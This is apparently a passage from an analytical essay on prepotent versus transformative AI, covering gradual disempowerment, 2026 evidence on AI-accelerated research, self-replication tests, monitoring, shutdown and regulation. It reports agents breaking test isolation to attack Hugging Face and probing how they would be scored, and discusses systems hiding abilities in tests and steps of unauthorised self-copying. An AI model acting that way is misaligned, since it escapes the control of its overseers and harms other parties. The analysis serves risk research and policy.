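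Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes their work but doesn't know of a good solution either. He thinks the problem would remain even if humanity survived the faster and more dramatic dangers.

### Would nobody stop it?

Why don't the AI systems in the production web warn anyone? If a company's management system does what the owners want, it should tell them that the company is helping to destroy their drinking water. It could also help them negotiate with other companies, whose owners need drinking water too.

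But the owners might hear the warning and carry on because they know a competitor will take their customers if they slow down. The competitor's owners are in the same position. A warning doesn't remove this pressure, and the owners might even ask their system for fewer warnings because discussing them takes time. The objection is convincing if AI helps ten thousand companies reach and enforce an agreement as much as it helps them compete. If it helps much more with competition, obedient AI could get everyone into trouble faster.

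It is also fair to ask whether competition would really force companies to neglect people. Suppose two automated companies are the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 30% a year. The other spends 1% of that investment on keeping people alive, and so grows by 29.7%. After 50 years the first company is only about 12% larger. (This assumes that the economy is already enormous. Early on, feeding and housing everyone would take much more than 1%.)

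Looking after people may therefore be affordable, but waiting for their decisions is much more expensive. A company whose managers take a day to approve a deal could lose most of its business to a competitor that approves it in a second. Competition might leave people comfortable but without control, so this calculation gives more reason to doubt that they will go extinct than to doubt that they will be disempowered.

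#### Owners and governments

People might lose control even if they still own the companies and make the laws. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued this in an interview with Robert Wiblin, using examples from history. Before the industrial revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Similarly, kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

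This is good evidence that people can lose their power while keeping their titles. It is weaker evidence for prepotence, because the aristocrats and kings lost their power to other people, who could have given it back, so humanity as a whole never lost control. As long as every owner's order to shut down an AI would still work, legal power is enough to prevent prepotence, though perhaps not to prevent harm. But legal ownership doesn't help if a company's machines don't follow the owner's orders and no police force can make them.

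#### Noticing and resisting

People might not notice that they were losing control, or might be unable to stop it if they did. Critch and Russell describe a turning point that is hard to see at the time because life is improving in almost every country. Kulveit and colleagues add that economic growth could hide a loss of influence. They also expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion, so people who noticed would have powerful opponents.

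Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this picture makes society too passive. He says that in stories of gradual disempowerment, technology develops by its own logic and people merely put up with the results. In his view, these stories include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

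Jedlička also thinks that people will react to what they *expect* AI to do. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they take out their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, fear of losing control could start a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", long before AI is able to take control of anything.

He is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, protests, regulation and revolution, and give reasons why each might become less effective. But he is right that they describe pressures more fully than people fighting back. It seems unlikely that the world would get from 2030 to 2050 without a single general strike, sabotaged data centre or government elected on a promise to ban automated companies. His criticism is a good reason to doubt any smooth timeline, including the one above for the machine economy.

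It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, and Jedlička doesn't promise one. In one of his examples, the success of the atomic bomb led governments to spend far more on military science. People who fear a rival's AI may hurry to build their own. A serious conflict could also destroy some of humanity's ability to act, which Critch and Krueger think is one way a system already in use could become unsurvivable. A war over whether to shut down the automated companies might end with a shutdown or leave nobody strong enough to carry one out.

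## What would show that AI is transformative or prepotent, and what the evidence of 2026 shows

In the invented timeline for the machine economy, automated firms do almost all the work in both 2047 and 2050, but they become prepotent only in 2050. Economic statistics for the two years would look nearly the same. Evidence that AI is transformative therefore doesn't show whether people could still stop it.

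Transformative effects appear in output, wages, employment and the pace of research, most of which people already measure. Prepotence concerns what would happen if people tried to stop a system, and the only direct test would be for everyone to try. If they failed, they would learn that the system was prepotent too late to do anything about it. Researchers therefore have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, past incidents, and how well people can shut down the systems they already have.

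### Firms, output and jobs

Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share is larger when counting people instead of firms, because big firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives both figures for firms, and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives a figure from a survey of individuals.

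| What the survey counts | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |

These figures can make growth look faster than it is because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses AI only for its invoices could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Poleg marks the change as a break in his chart in *Firms using AI* and warns against reading the jump as growth. Adoption was already rising quickly before the change, by 68% in the year to September 2025 according to Allen.

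A firm also counts as a user whether it has AI write one advertisement or run the whole business. Nine in ten firms could use AI without anything like an industrial revolution, so output is better evidence than adoption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured abilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years.

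That is about 0.27% a year, roughly a hundredth of the 27 or so percentage points that Cotra's tenfold acceleration would add. The executives may be wrong, and GDP misses some of the benefit, since people can get a lot of use out of a chatbot that costs them little or nothing. But an ongoing industrial revolution would show up in the statistics despite both problems.

Employment has changed more, at least in companies that use AI heavily. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that junior staff have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires since early 2025 at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and hired more technical staff overall, so the drop reflects a change in whom it hired, not a hiring freeze.

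Anthropic also interviewed 58 of its customers for a report published on 23 November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese-language account, employees had lost their jobs because of automation at only two of the 58. About two-thirds of the companies had cut back on hiring because of AI, though ten had hired more. These are customers of an AI company, so the results are weak evidence about the average employer. They do suggest that layoff statistics would be slow to reveal automation, because a firm can shrink a department for years just by not replacing people who leave.

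Judged by its measured effects, AI was not yet transformative in 2026. It might reach the level at which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place electricity if adoption continues to spread, but the evidence so far fits about equally well with AI being only a useful new kind of office software.

### What AI can do without human help

Low adoption doesn't rule out transformative AI under Karnofsky's detailed definition, because two of its three descriptions require only that AI be able to do scientists' work, or most of the paid work of 2016, without human help.

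The most detailed public evidence about unaided research comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company first published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examines internal records such as Slack messages and rates pieces of work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

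In August, Claude worked at AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leading" the work, on 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so AL3 must have accounted for roughly two-thirds. None was at AL5, where the AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution.

The increase is large, but Anthropic measured it, used its own models for the ratings, and has a commercial interest in Claude looking capable. Its staffing report also shows that the AI still needs a lot of help. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents (AI programs that carry out a series of steps towards a task) were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. Yet agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person's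 instructions, feedback or approval. The share of sessions that people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

This is a long way from research without human help. Even a score of 100% at AL5 wouldn't quite meet Karnofsky's science description, which is about developing technology other than AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving an algorithm's score on a benchmark, from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI might become very good at improving AI but remain much less useful for tasks such as designing a fusion reactor, where researchers have to build things and wait for the results.

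The jobs description is harder to judge. Anthropic's index covers one company whose technical staff work mostly at computers, while many full-time jobs in 2016 were in fields, kitchens and lorries. AI could still qualify through the test based on wages, but that would require evidence that it can do well-paid office work unaided and at a similar cost, which neither the adoption surveys nor the index provides.

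Karnofsky's remaining description covers technology such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Showing that AI fits it would require other evidence, because business surveys and GDP would not reveal that a government had used AI to end political opposition.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

If AI improves AI quickly enough, an economy that looks ordinary now might not stay that way for long. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when progress would become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI would keep improving faster and faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and computer chips.

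Their basic model is a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × research gain per point × points from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the ratio is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, measures capability. Its relation to computing power implies a value of about 6.5 for the last term, meaning that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. The middle term then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point of capability would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

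Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, which comes to 9% per point because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure below 9%.

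The 9% gain is an average over the whole period, so the latest gain may be closer to the 15% threshold. If the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as fast, and the next eight multiplied their speed by another 3.1, the total would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from about 3% to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues do think the gain has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of them emphasise that their calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

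There are also good reasons to think the loop might weaken. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and AI that supplies more ideas doesn't automatically supply more chips. The easiest improvements may run out, and progress may depend on new data that AI can't easily produce. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as open possibilities, which seems right, since companies publish very little about how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

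#### A study from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. METR later had inside access to Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw information about training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

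Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use in research and development, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working by itself.

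If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits reasonably well with Anthropic's own risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the latest AI model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In the model above, a speed-up of a little over nine times across the same 16 points would be enough to reach 15% per point, so the 12-fold figure would be alarming if taken at face value. But it came from the highest answers, and the polls concerned a more recent AI model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.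 Even engineers who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

METR's estimate is the best evidence, but readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic, which could censor confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. The index also measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

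The study shows that AI research had already sped up well before AI could do it alone. METR's review had criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility. Anyone watching for AL5 as the first sign of acceleration would have missed the speedup. But a doubling isn't a self-sustaining acceleration, since Anthropic was still adding staff and chips. It is even further from a tenfold increase in the growth of the world economy.

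### Could people stop the systems of 2026?

In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI then in use posed no existential risk because its abilities and uses were too limited. They were judging much weaker systems, so their conclusion can't settle the question now.

AI has so far changed the Earth far less than humanity has, but that doesn't settle whether it is prepotent either, because the impact condition covers everything a deployment would lead to, including effects that haven't happened yet. Similarly, a patient with an infected wound may feel fine when the bacteria are about to kill them. Asking what would happen if people tried to stop AI today gives better evidence.

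AI still depends on people in ways they could use to stop it. If Anthropic's employees stopped answering their agents, the agents that wait for instructions would stay idle. If engineers stopped maintaining power stations and chip factories, the computers would eventually fail. People can also block new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is modest evidence, because cancelling a planned data centre is easier than closing one that hospitals and banks rely on. But the unstoppability condition assumes that everyone agrees to act, and together they could do far more than a few local campaigns.

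Critch and Krueger distinguish being able to instruct an AI system from being able to control it. Control covers what people can still do when a system no longer follows instructions properly, such as shutting it down, repairing it or taking it apart. They note that the owners of most machines could safely shut them down, but that some machines have no owner. Nobody owns the internet, for example, and it would be hard to shut down by legitimate means. A successful shutdown inside one company is therefore weak evidence that people could shut down AI that has spread to computers all over the world.

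#### Testing one ability at a time

Researchers can break the ability to self-copy into parts and test each one in a closed environment, because releasing a self-copying system to see whether people catch it would be unsafe. To copy itself without permission, a system would have to obtain computing power, get its own software past the security around it, start the copy, and keep it running.

A system that succeeds at each of these four steps 80% of the time would complete all four about 41% of the time if the steps were independent. Whether this is dangerous depends on R, the average number of working copies each copy makes before people delete it. The copies spread if R is greater than 1 and die out if it is less.

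If a system succeeds in 5% of its attempts to copy itself and makes 30 attempts before anyone deletes it, it produces an average of 1.5 new copies, so its R is 1.5. At that rate, the 20th generation would have over 3,000 copies for every original. If people deleted copies twice as fast, each would make 15 attempts, R would fall to 0.75, and the system would disappear. A system with a low test score can therefore be more dangerous than one with a high score, because R also depends on how quickly people delete the copies.

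A closed test usually leaves out the people who would try to stop an AI system from replicating. It may have no bank checking customers' identities, no cloud company noticing an unpaid bill and no security team looking for the copies. It may also leave out ways to succeed, such as bribing an employee. Failing at an essential step is decent evidence that a system can't replicate yet, provided it really tried. Passing every step would show that it had the parts of a dangerous ability, but not that it could evade everyone trying to stop it.

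#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's report, also published in August, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI also paused some of its training.

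The incident suggests that these agents were not prepotent, because one company seems to have been able to stop them. The attack also fell far short of the impact condition, since the agents got out of a test and into another company's systems, but not into the world's mines and power stations.

But the fact that people contained the agents doesn't show how much more capable the agents would have had to be for containment to fail. In the model of machines that double every ten days, people can win as long as there are fewer than about 14,400 machines. Someone who had watched people eliminate 700 of them would know that the limit was above 700, but not whether it was 1,000 or a million.

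METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. A system that isn't trying to survive is easier to shut down than one that has prepared for a shutdown, so the incident is weak evidence of how people would deal with determined resistance.

The more worrying part is that OpenAI didn't identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended. If the agents had been copying themselves onto other people's computers and doubling in number every day, there would have been 128 times as many after a week. Wiener warned about this kind of delay.

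### When a system hides what it can do

Tests of ability assume that a system does its best, but as Critch and Krueger foresaw, a dangerous system may escape detection, either because it plans to or because the selection process accidentally favours systems that do. They wanted a rigorous theory for recognising prepotence and said that an adequate one would have to account for systematic concealment.

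Concealment is worse than ordinary error because more testing doesn't fix it. If one test misses 20% of dangerous systems, three independent tests would all miss the same dangerous system only 0.8% of the time. But if a third of dangerous systems behave harmlessly whenever they are tested, developers will miss at least that third even if they run a hundred tests.

A system that copies itself in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may either be unable to or only be behaving as if it were. Tests therefore show only the minimum a system can do, and incidents show only the minimum that people can stop. The safety margin is the gap between what people can stop and what a system can do, so these two minimums aren't enough to determine how large it is or whether it exists.

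Of the abilities that might make AI prepotent, technological autonomy should be easier to detect than replication. A company wants its AI to be good at research, so it would probably reject or retrain a system that pretended to be bad at it. But hardly any customer wants software that can secretly copy itself, so a system could hide that ability without seeming less useful. Transformative effects should be easier still to detect, because people would notice a change as large as a doubling of the economy's output.

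Watching systems during ordinary work is a partial remedy, because a system would have to hide its abilities all the time, not only in tests. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that it screened every action before an agent carried it out. The company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Mint adds that another system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and that people look at about 50 of the most serious.

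These figures show that Anthropic can intervene before its agents act, which is a form of control, but not how many harmful actions it failed to recognise. If the screening missed one harmful action in every million decisions, it would have missed at least a thousand in August, none of them counted among the 21,000 it blocked.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing their staff instead of the system. They could hold unannounced drills in which staff must find every running copy of a system and cut its power, and measure how long this takes. The system's honesty would matter much less, since a computer without power stops no matter what its software can do. Staff would still miss any copy that nobody knew about.

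## What the distinction changes in forecasting, research and regulation

The main practical difference between prepotent AI and the rest of transformative AI is that people have to make prepotent AI safe before they release it, because they can't stop it afterwards. They can release other transformative AI, see what goes wrong and correct their mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI technology has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of causing a loss. If people can stop the technology in time, the loss is only 2, so the expected value of deploying it is

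0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.7.

If they can't stop it, the loss is 100, and the expected value is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1.

The chance that something goes wrong is 10% either way, but deploying the technology makes sense only if people can stop it.

If deployment brings either a gain of 1 or a loss of L, it is worthwhile on average only if the chance of the loss is below 1/(1 + L). This threshold is one in three for a loss of 2 and about one in a hundred for a loss of 100. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that the physicist Arthur Compton thought any risk above three in a million was too high. By this formula, that limit makes sense if the loss is about 330,000 times the gain. The paper warns that governments in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

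It isn't enough that people *could* stop the technology. If s is the chance that they actually stop it in time, the expected value is

0.9 − 0.1 × [2s + 100(1 − s)],

which is positive only if s is above about 93%. If people would stop the technology in time only nine times out of ten, perhaps because they argue for too long, the expected value is −0.28. Such a technology isn't prepotent on the strict reading, but deploying it is still a bad bet.

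### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied similar choices about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticised studies of pollution for treating uncertain damage as certain. Their work led to a general result about irreversible decisions, which Fisher (1997) restates simply in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

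Someone owns a piece of wild land and can develop it now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent. By the time of the later decision, the owner will have learned how much the land is worth in each state. Let D be its later value if developed and P its later value if preserved, and let E stand for an average over everything the owner might learn. The value of being able to learn before choosing is then

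E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]) ≥ 0.

The first part is what an owner can expect if they learn the facts and then pick the better option. The second is what they can expect if they have to pick now, using only averages. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher points out that this is true even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

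Suppose the developers of the AI technology in the earlier example can wait a year for a test that will show for certain whether it would go wrong. Waiting reduces the gain by a quarter. They then have a 90% chance of deploying a safe technology and gaining 0.75, and otherwise they deploy nothing.

| | Deploy now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop the technology in time | +0.7 | +0.675 |
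| People can't stop it | −9.1 | +0.675 |

The developers should wait if nobody could stop the technology, but if someone could, they do slightly better by releasing it at once. If waiting reduced the gain by only a tenth, waiting would be worth 0.81, and they should wait in both cases.

The result applies to any irreversible step, including a step to transformative AI that people can stop but whose effects they can't undo. Prepotent AI is the extreme case, because people couldn't stop the transformation, whatever they later learned.

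Waiting isn't always right, though. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that waiting has this kind of value only if people can learn something in the meantime. This is difficult with AI because some side effects appear only when very many people use a system. Developers can learn about these effects by releasing a technology that people can stop, but if the technology is prepotent, they would learn about them too late to stop it.

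Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the planet keeps warming while governments wait. Similarly, if useful AI is delayed, people it would have cured could die, and Critch and Krueger note that safe AI might help prevent other catastrophes. A rival may also deploy the same technology while a developer waits, in which case waiting would not have kept any options open.

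The value of waiting is not always large. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing before they could learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for cleaner water. An AI company can't use either result to work out how long to wait.

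### What forecasts put a date on

Forecasts of advanced AI usually estimate when AI will gain some ability or have some economic effect. In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that Critch and Krueger quote, the ability was high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave it a 10% chance of arriving within nine years (by about 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (by about 2061). Respondents in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those in North America in 74.

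Karnofsky's forecast for 2036 was about transformative AI, and Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a model powerful enough to bring it about. AI has advanced so much since then that the forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. But even an up-to-date forecast of AGI or explosive growth wouldn't show when people would lose the ability to stop the technology.

The median respondent to the 2016 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. This estimate, too, doesn't measure how long people could still change course.

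A forecast of transformative AI sets an upper limit on the probability of prepotent AI, because prepotent AI is a kind of transformative AI. If there is a 10% chance of transformative AI by a certain year, there is at most a 10% chance of prepotent AI by then. But the limit holds only if the forecaster dates transformative AI from its deployment. If the forecaster dates it from observed economic growth, prepotent AI could arrive years before that growth appears.

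#### Two dates that people could confuse

In the hypothetical timeline for the machine economy, automated firms become transformative around 2040 and prepotent in 2050. A government that mistook 2040 for the date of prepotence might give up on regulation while it could still shut the firms down. Or it might find in 2041 that it could still shut down every firm, conclude that the warnings had been false, and become less cautious nine years before prepotence.

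A government could make the opposite mistake. If it heard that people would keep control until 2050 and assumed little would change before then, it would be ten years late in helping people who had lost their jobs.

Preparing too late for prepotence is worse than preparing too early. A government that builds the ability to shut down AI ten years before it needs to wastes some money, but one that starts a year too late may be unable to recover.

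#### Prepotence with little economic warning

In the model of machines that double every ten days, people lose their chance to stop them after about 72 days, when there are still fewer than 15,000. Governments usually publish growth figures every three months, so this could happen between two releases. The machines would be transformative as soon as they became prepotent, because both definitions cover what a deployment will lead to, but anyone waiting for growth to speed up would see nothing unusual at that point.

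AI progress inside a laboratory could also be too fast for annual growth statistics to track. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade's worth would happen in a year, and a government would get only one annual growth figure for that period. They think people would very probably lose control of such a process at full speed, perhaps irreversibly, partly because nobody could safely test its later stages in advance.

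That forecast depends on whether more AI researchers produce progress so quickly, which is uncertain because experiments also need chips and time. But it shows why forecasters worried about control should watch what happens inside AI companies as well as in the wider economy.

A forecast of prepotence has to cover both what AI will be able to do and what people will be able to do about it. It is also hard to score, because if the AI turned out to be unsurvivable, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Questions would be more useful if people could check the answers while still in control. For instance, forecasters could estimate by what year a large company will fail, during a drill, to shut down every known copy of its best model within a day. This wouldn't predict when AI will become prepotent, but several failed drills would be a reason to act faster.

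### Choosing what to research

Many of the 29 research directions that Critch and Krueger consider could help people recognise prepotence or avoid other mistakes that could lead to unsurvivable AI, but the same work could also backfire.

| Research | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that show how an AI system works | Developers notice before release that people couldn't stop it | Engineers build more complex systems, which the tools can't explain |
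| Detailed models of human thinking | AI systems understand better what people want | A system uses the models to manipulate whole societies |
| Systems that defer to people | A system leaves important decisions to humans | One person mistakenly has a city's electricity shut off |
| Systems that allow for being one of many copies | A system that suspects it is a faulty copy accepts correction | It works out when someone is testing it, and behaves differently |

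Several of these methods are attractive for ordinary AI, so a company might adopt them for the reasons in the second column alone. The third column matters more for prepotent AI, because a method that fails only with the most powerful systems could fail when nobody can correct it. Critch and Krueger warn that "just turn it off", which works for many simple machines, could give people false confidence about AI that society depends on or that would resist being turned off.

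Turning a system off safely can be difficult even if it doesn't resist. A system flying an aircraft, for example, has to hand control to a pilot who is ready to take over before it stops. Shutting down many systems at once may be dangerous even if each could be shut down safely on its own. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, which can manage if one doctor is off sick but not if every doctor is. Shutting down only some of the systems could also be dangerous, as it would be if air traffic controllers stopped work while pilots kept taking off. It also isn't clear what it means to shut down a system that has already sent its code to another machine.

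Research on shutdown is valuable for keeping AI stoppable. Critch and Krueger suggest regular drills in which AI hands control to people. The drills would also give people work and keep their minds active, which might counter some of the weakness that comes from leaving everything to machines.

#### Many people and many systems

Researchers often start with the problem of getting one AI system to do what one person wants, which Critch and Krueger call single/single delegation. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions give tasks to many systems. Critch and Krueger expect any powerful system to have many copies and owners before long, so they want researchers to prepare for multi/multi delegation early.

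Better single/single methods could therefore be harmful if companies deploy them before anyone understands how the resulting systems affect each other. This is why Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from those of deployment. A discovery about controlling one system could help researchers learn to control many, but it could also tempt companies to release thousands before that work is finished.

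Joint oversight could also help with decisions about release. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can release it, the chance that at least one will is about 23%. If at least three must approve, the chance of release falls to about 0.1%. Critch and Krueger expect a committee from several institutions to take fewer risks than one institution alone, partly because its members can pool what they know.

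But this advantage is much smaller if the members make the same mistakes. Critch and Krueger warn that institutions that work together may fall into groupthink, become dependent on each other, or collude to gain too much power. If all five companies relied on the same faulty test, requiring more of them to approve would barely help.

The concept of prepotence doesn't determine which of the 29 research directions a funder should support, and Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid ranking them. Someone who expects one company to build a prepotent system would probably favour methods for understanding single systems, while someone who expects a machine economy would have more reason to study interactions among many systems.

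### Rules about size, effects and control

A law that applied only after AI had become prepotent would come too late for the government to stop the transformation. Lawmakers therefore need an earlier sign. They could look at the size of a model, its effects on the economy, or how well people can control it, though a rule based on any one of these would miss something.

| Hypothetical AI | Rule about training size | Rule about economic effect | Rule about control of each model |
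|---|---|---|---|
| A huge, obedient system that makes the economy grow ten times faster | Applies | Applies, once growth rises | Finds no problem |
| A small program that nobody can remove from the world's computers | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply until it does economic damage | Finds the problem, if someone tests for it |
| A thousand companies whose systems each obey their makers, but which nobody can stop together | Applies to the large models | Applies | Finds no problem in any one model |

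The last case is possible because a model could follow every instruction in a company's test and still help build mines and factories that run without it.

European rules address both the scale of a model's training and the risk of losing control of it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the code of practice, the makers of such models should consider loss of control, among other risks. The scale of training is easy to measure before release, so it is a practical way to decide which companies have to look for these risks. But it is only a rough guide, because better algorithms could make a model trained with fewer operations just as dangerous.

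The large AI companies also have safety frameworks, which typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. These frameworks are more useful than rules about economic growth for preventing prepotence, because a company can test for an ability before release. But such tests mainly measure the model, and prepotence also depends on whether people outside the company could stop the model. A framework would cover more of the problem if it also required shutdown drills and a new assessment whenever society came to depend more heavily on a model.

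Rules about economic effects are better suited to problems that people can correct. Governments can raise unemployment benefits when jobs disappear, or tax automated firms when profits rise. They should not need proof that a technology is controllable before helping people it has put out of work.

#### Tools instead of autonomous AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building powerful AI tools but not autonomous general AI. Developers would have to follow such a rule before deploying an AI, without waiting to see its effect on the economy. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human, he argues that nobody knows how to make very advanced AI either fully obedient or genuinely concerned about people. He also expects competition to force companies and armies to hand over more and more control, even if they would rather keep it. For example, a chief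 executive whose AI adviser is nearly always right may end up just clicking "yes, go ahead".

Aguirre thinks people will eventually be no more able to turn off the AI systems in charge than they are to turn off oil companies, the internet or capitalism. If "cannot stop" is read strictly, these comparisons don't show that the AI would be prepotent, because people could close every oil company if they all agreed. Aguirre describes a world in which nobody manages to stop AI, which can be very worrying even if stopping it remains possible.

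His proposal would rule out many of the systems that seem most likely to become prepotent. But it might not cover a narrow machine that copies itself, which needs no general intelligence. His example of the chief executive also shows how a tool could gradually take over even while a person approves each decision. The rule would therefore have to limit how people use tools as well as which systems they build.

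#### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses. They doubt countries would trust each other to keep one, and they think treaties without a threat of force would be worthless. They propose relying instead on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seeks complete dominance through AI or risks losing control of it. Rivals might begin by spying and secretly damaging a model's training, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

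The proposal assumes that rivals can still stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think they currently can, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and would still not protect it from hackers or disloyal employees. They want countries to deliberately keep data centres vulnerable, build them far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless one by mistake. They also mention joint off switches.

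Sabotage is much less useful after a dangerous system has spread, since a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. A missile can destroy the place where a model was trained without affecting a copy on another continent. Rivals would also have to act quickly. If AI research were going ten times as fast as now, a secret project that went unnoticed for a month would make as much progress as it would in ten months at today's pace.

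The threat doesn't work well against a machine economy either, because there is no single project to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe how people might come to depend on AI so much that switching it off could make essential services collapse. The more hospitals and food suppliers relied on the same data centres as a dangerous project, the more harm sabotage would do, and the less willing a government might be to carry it out.

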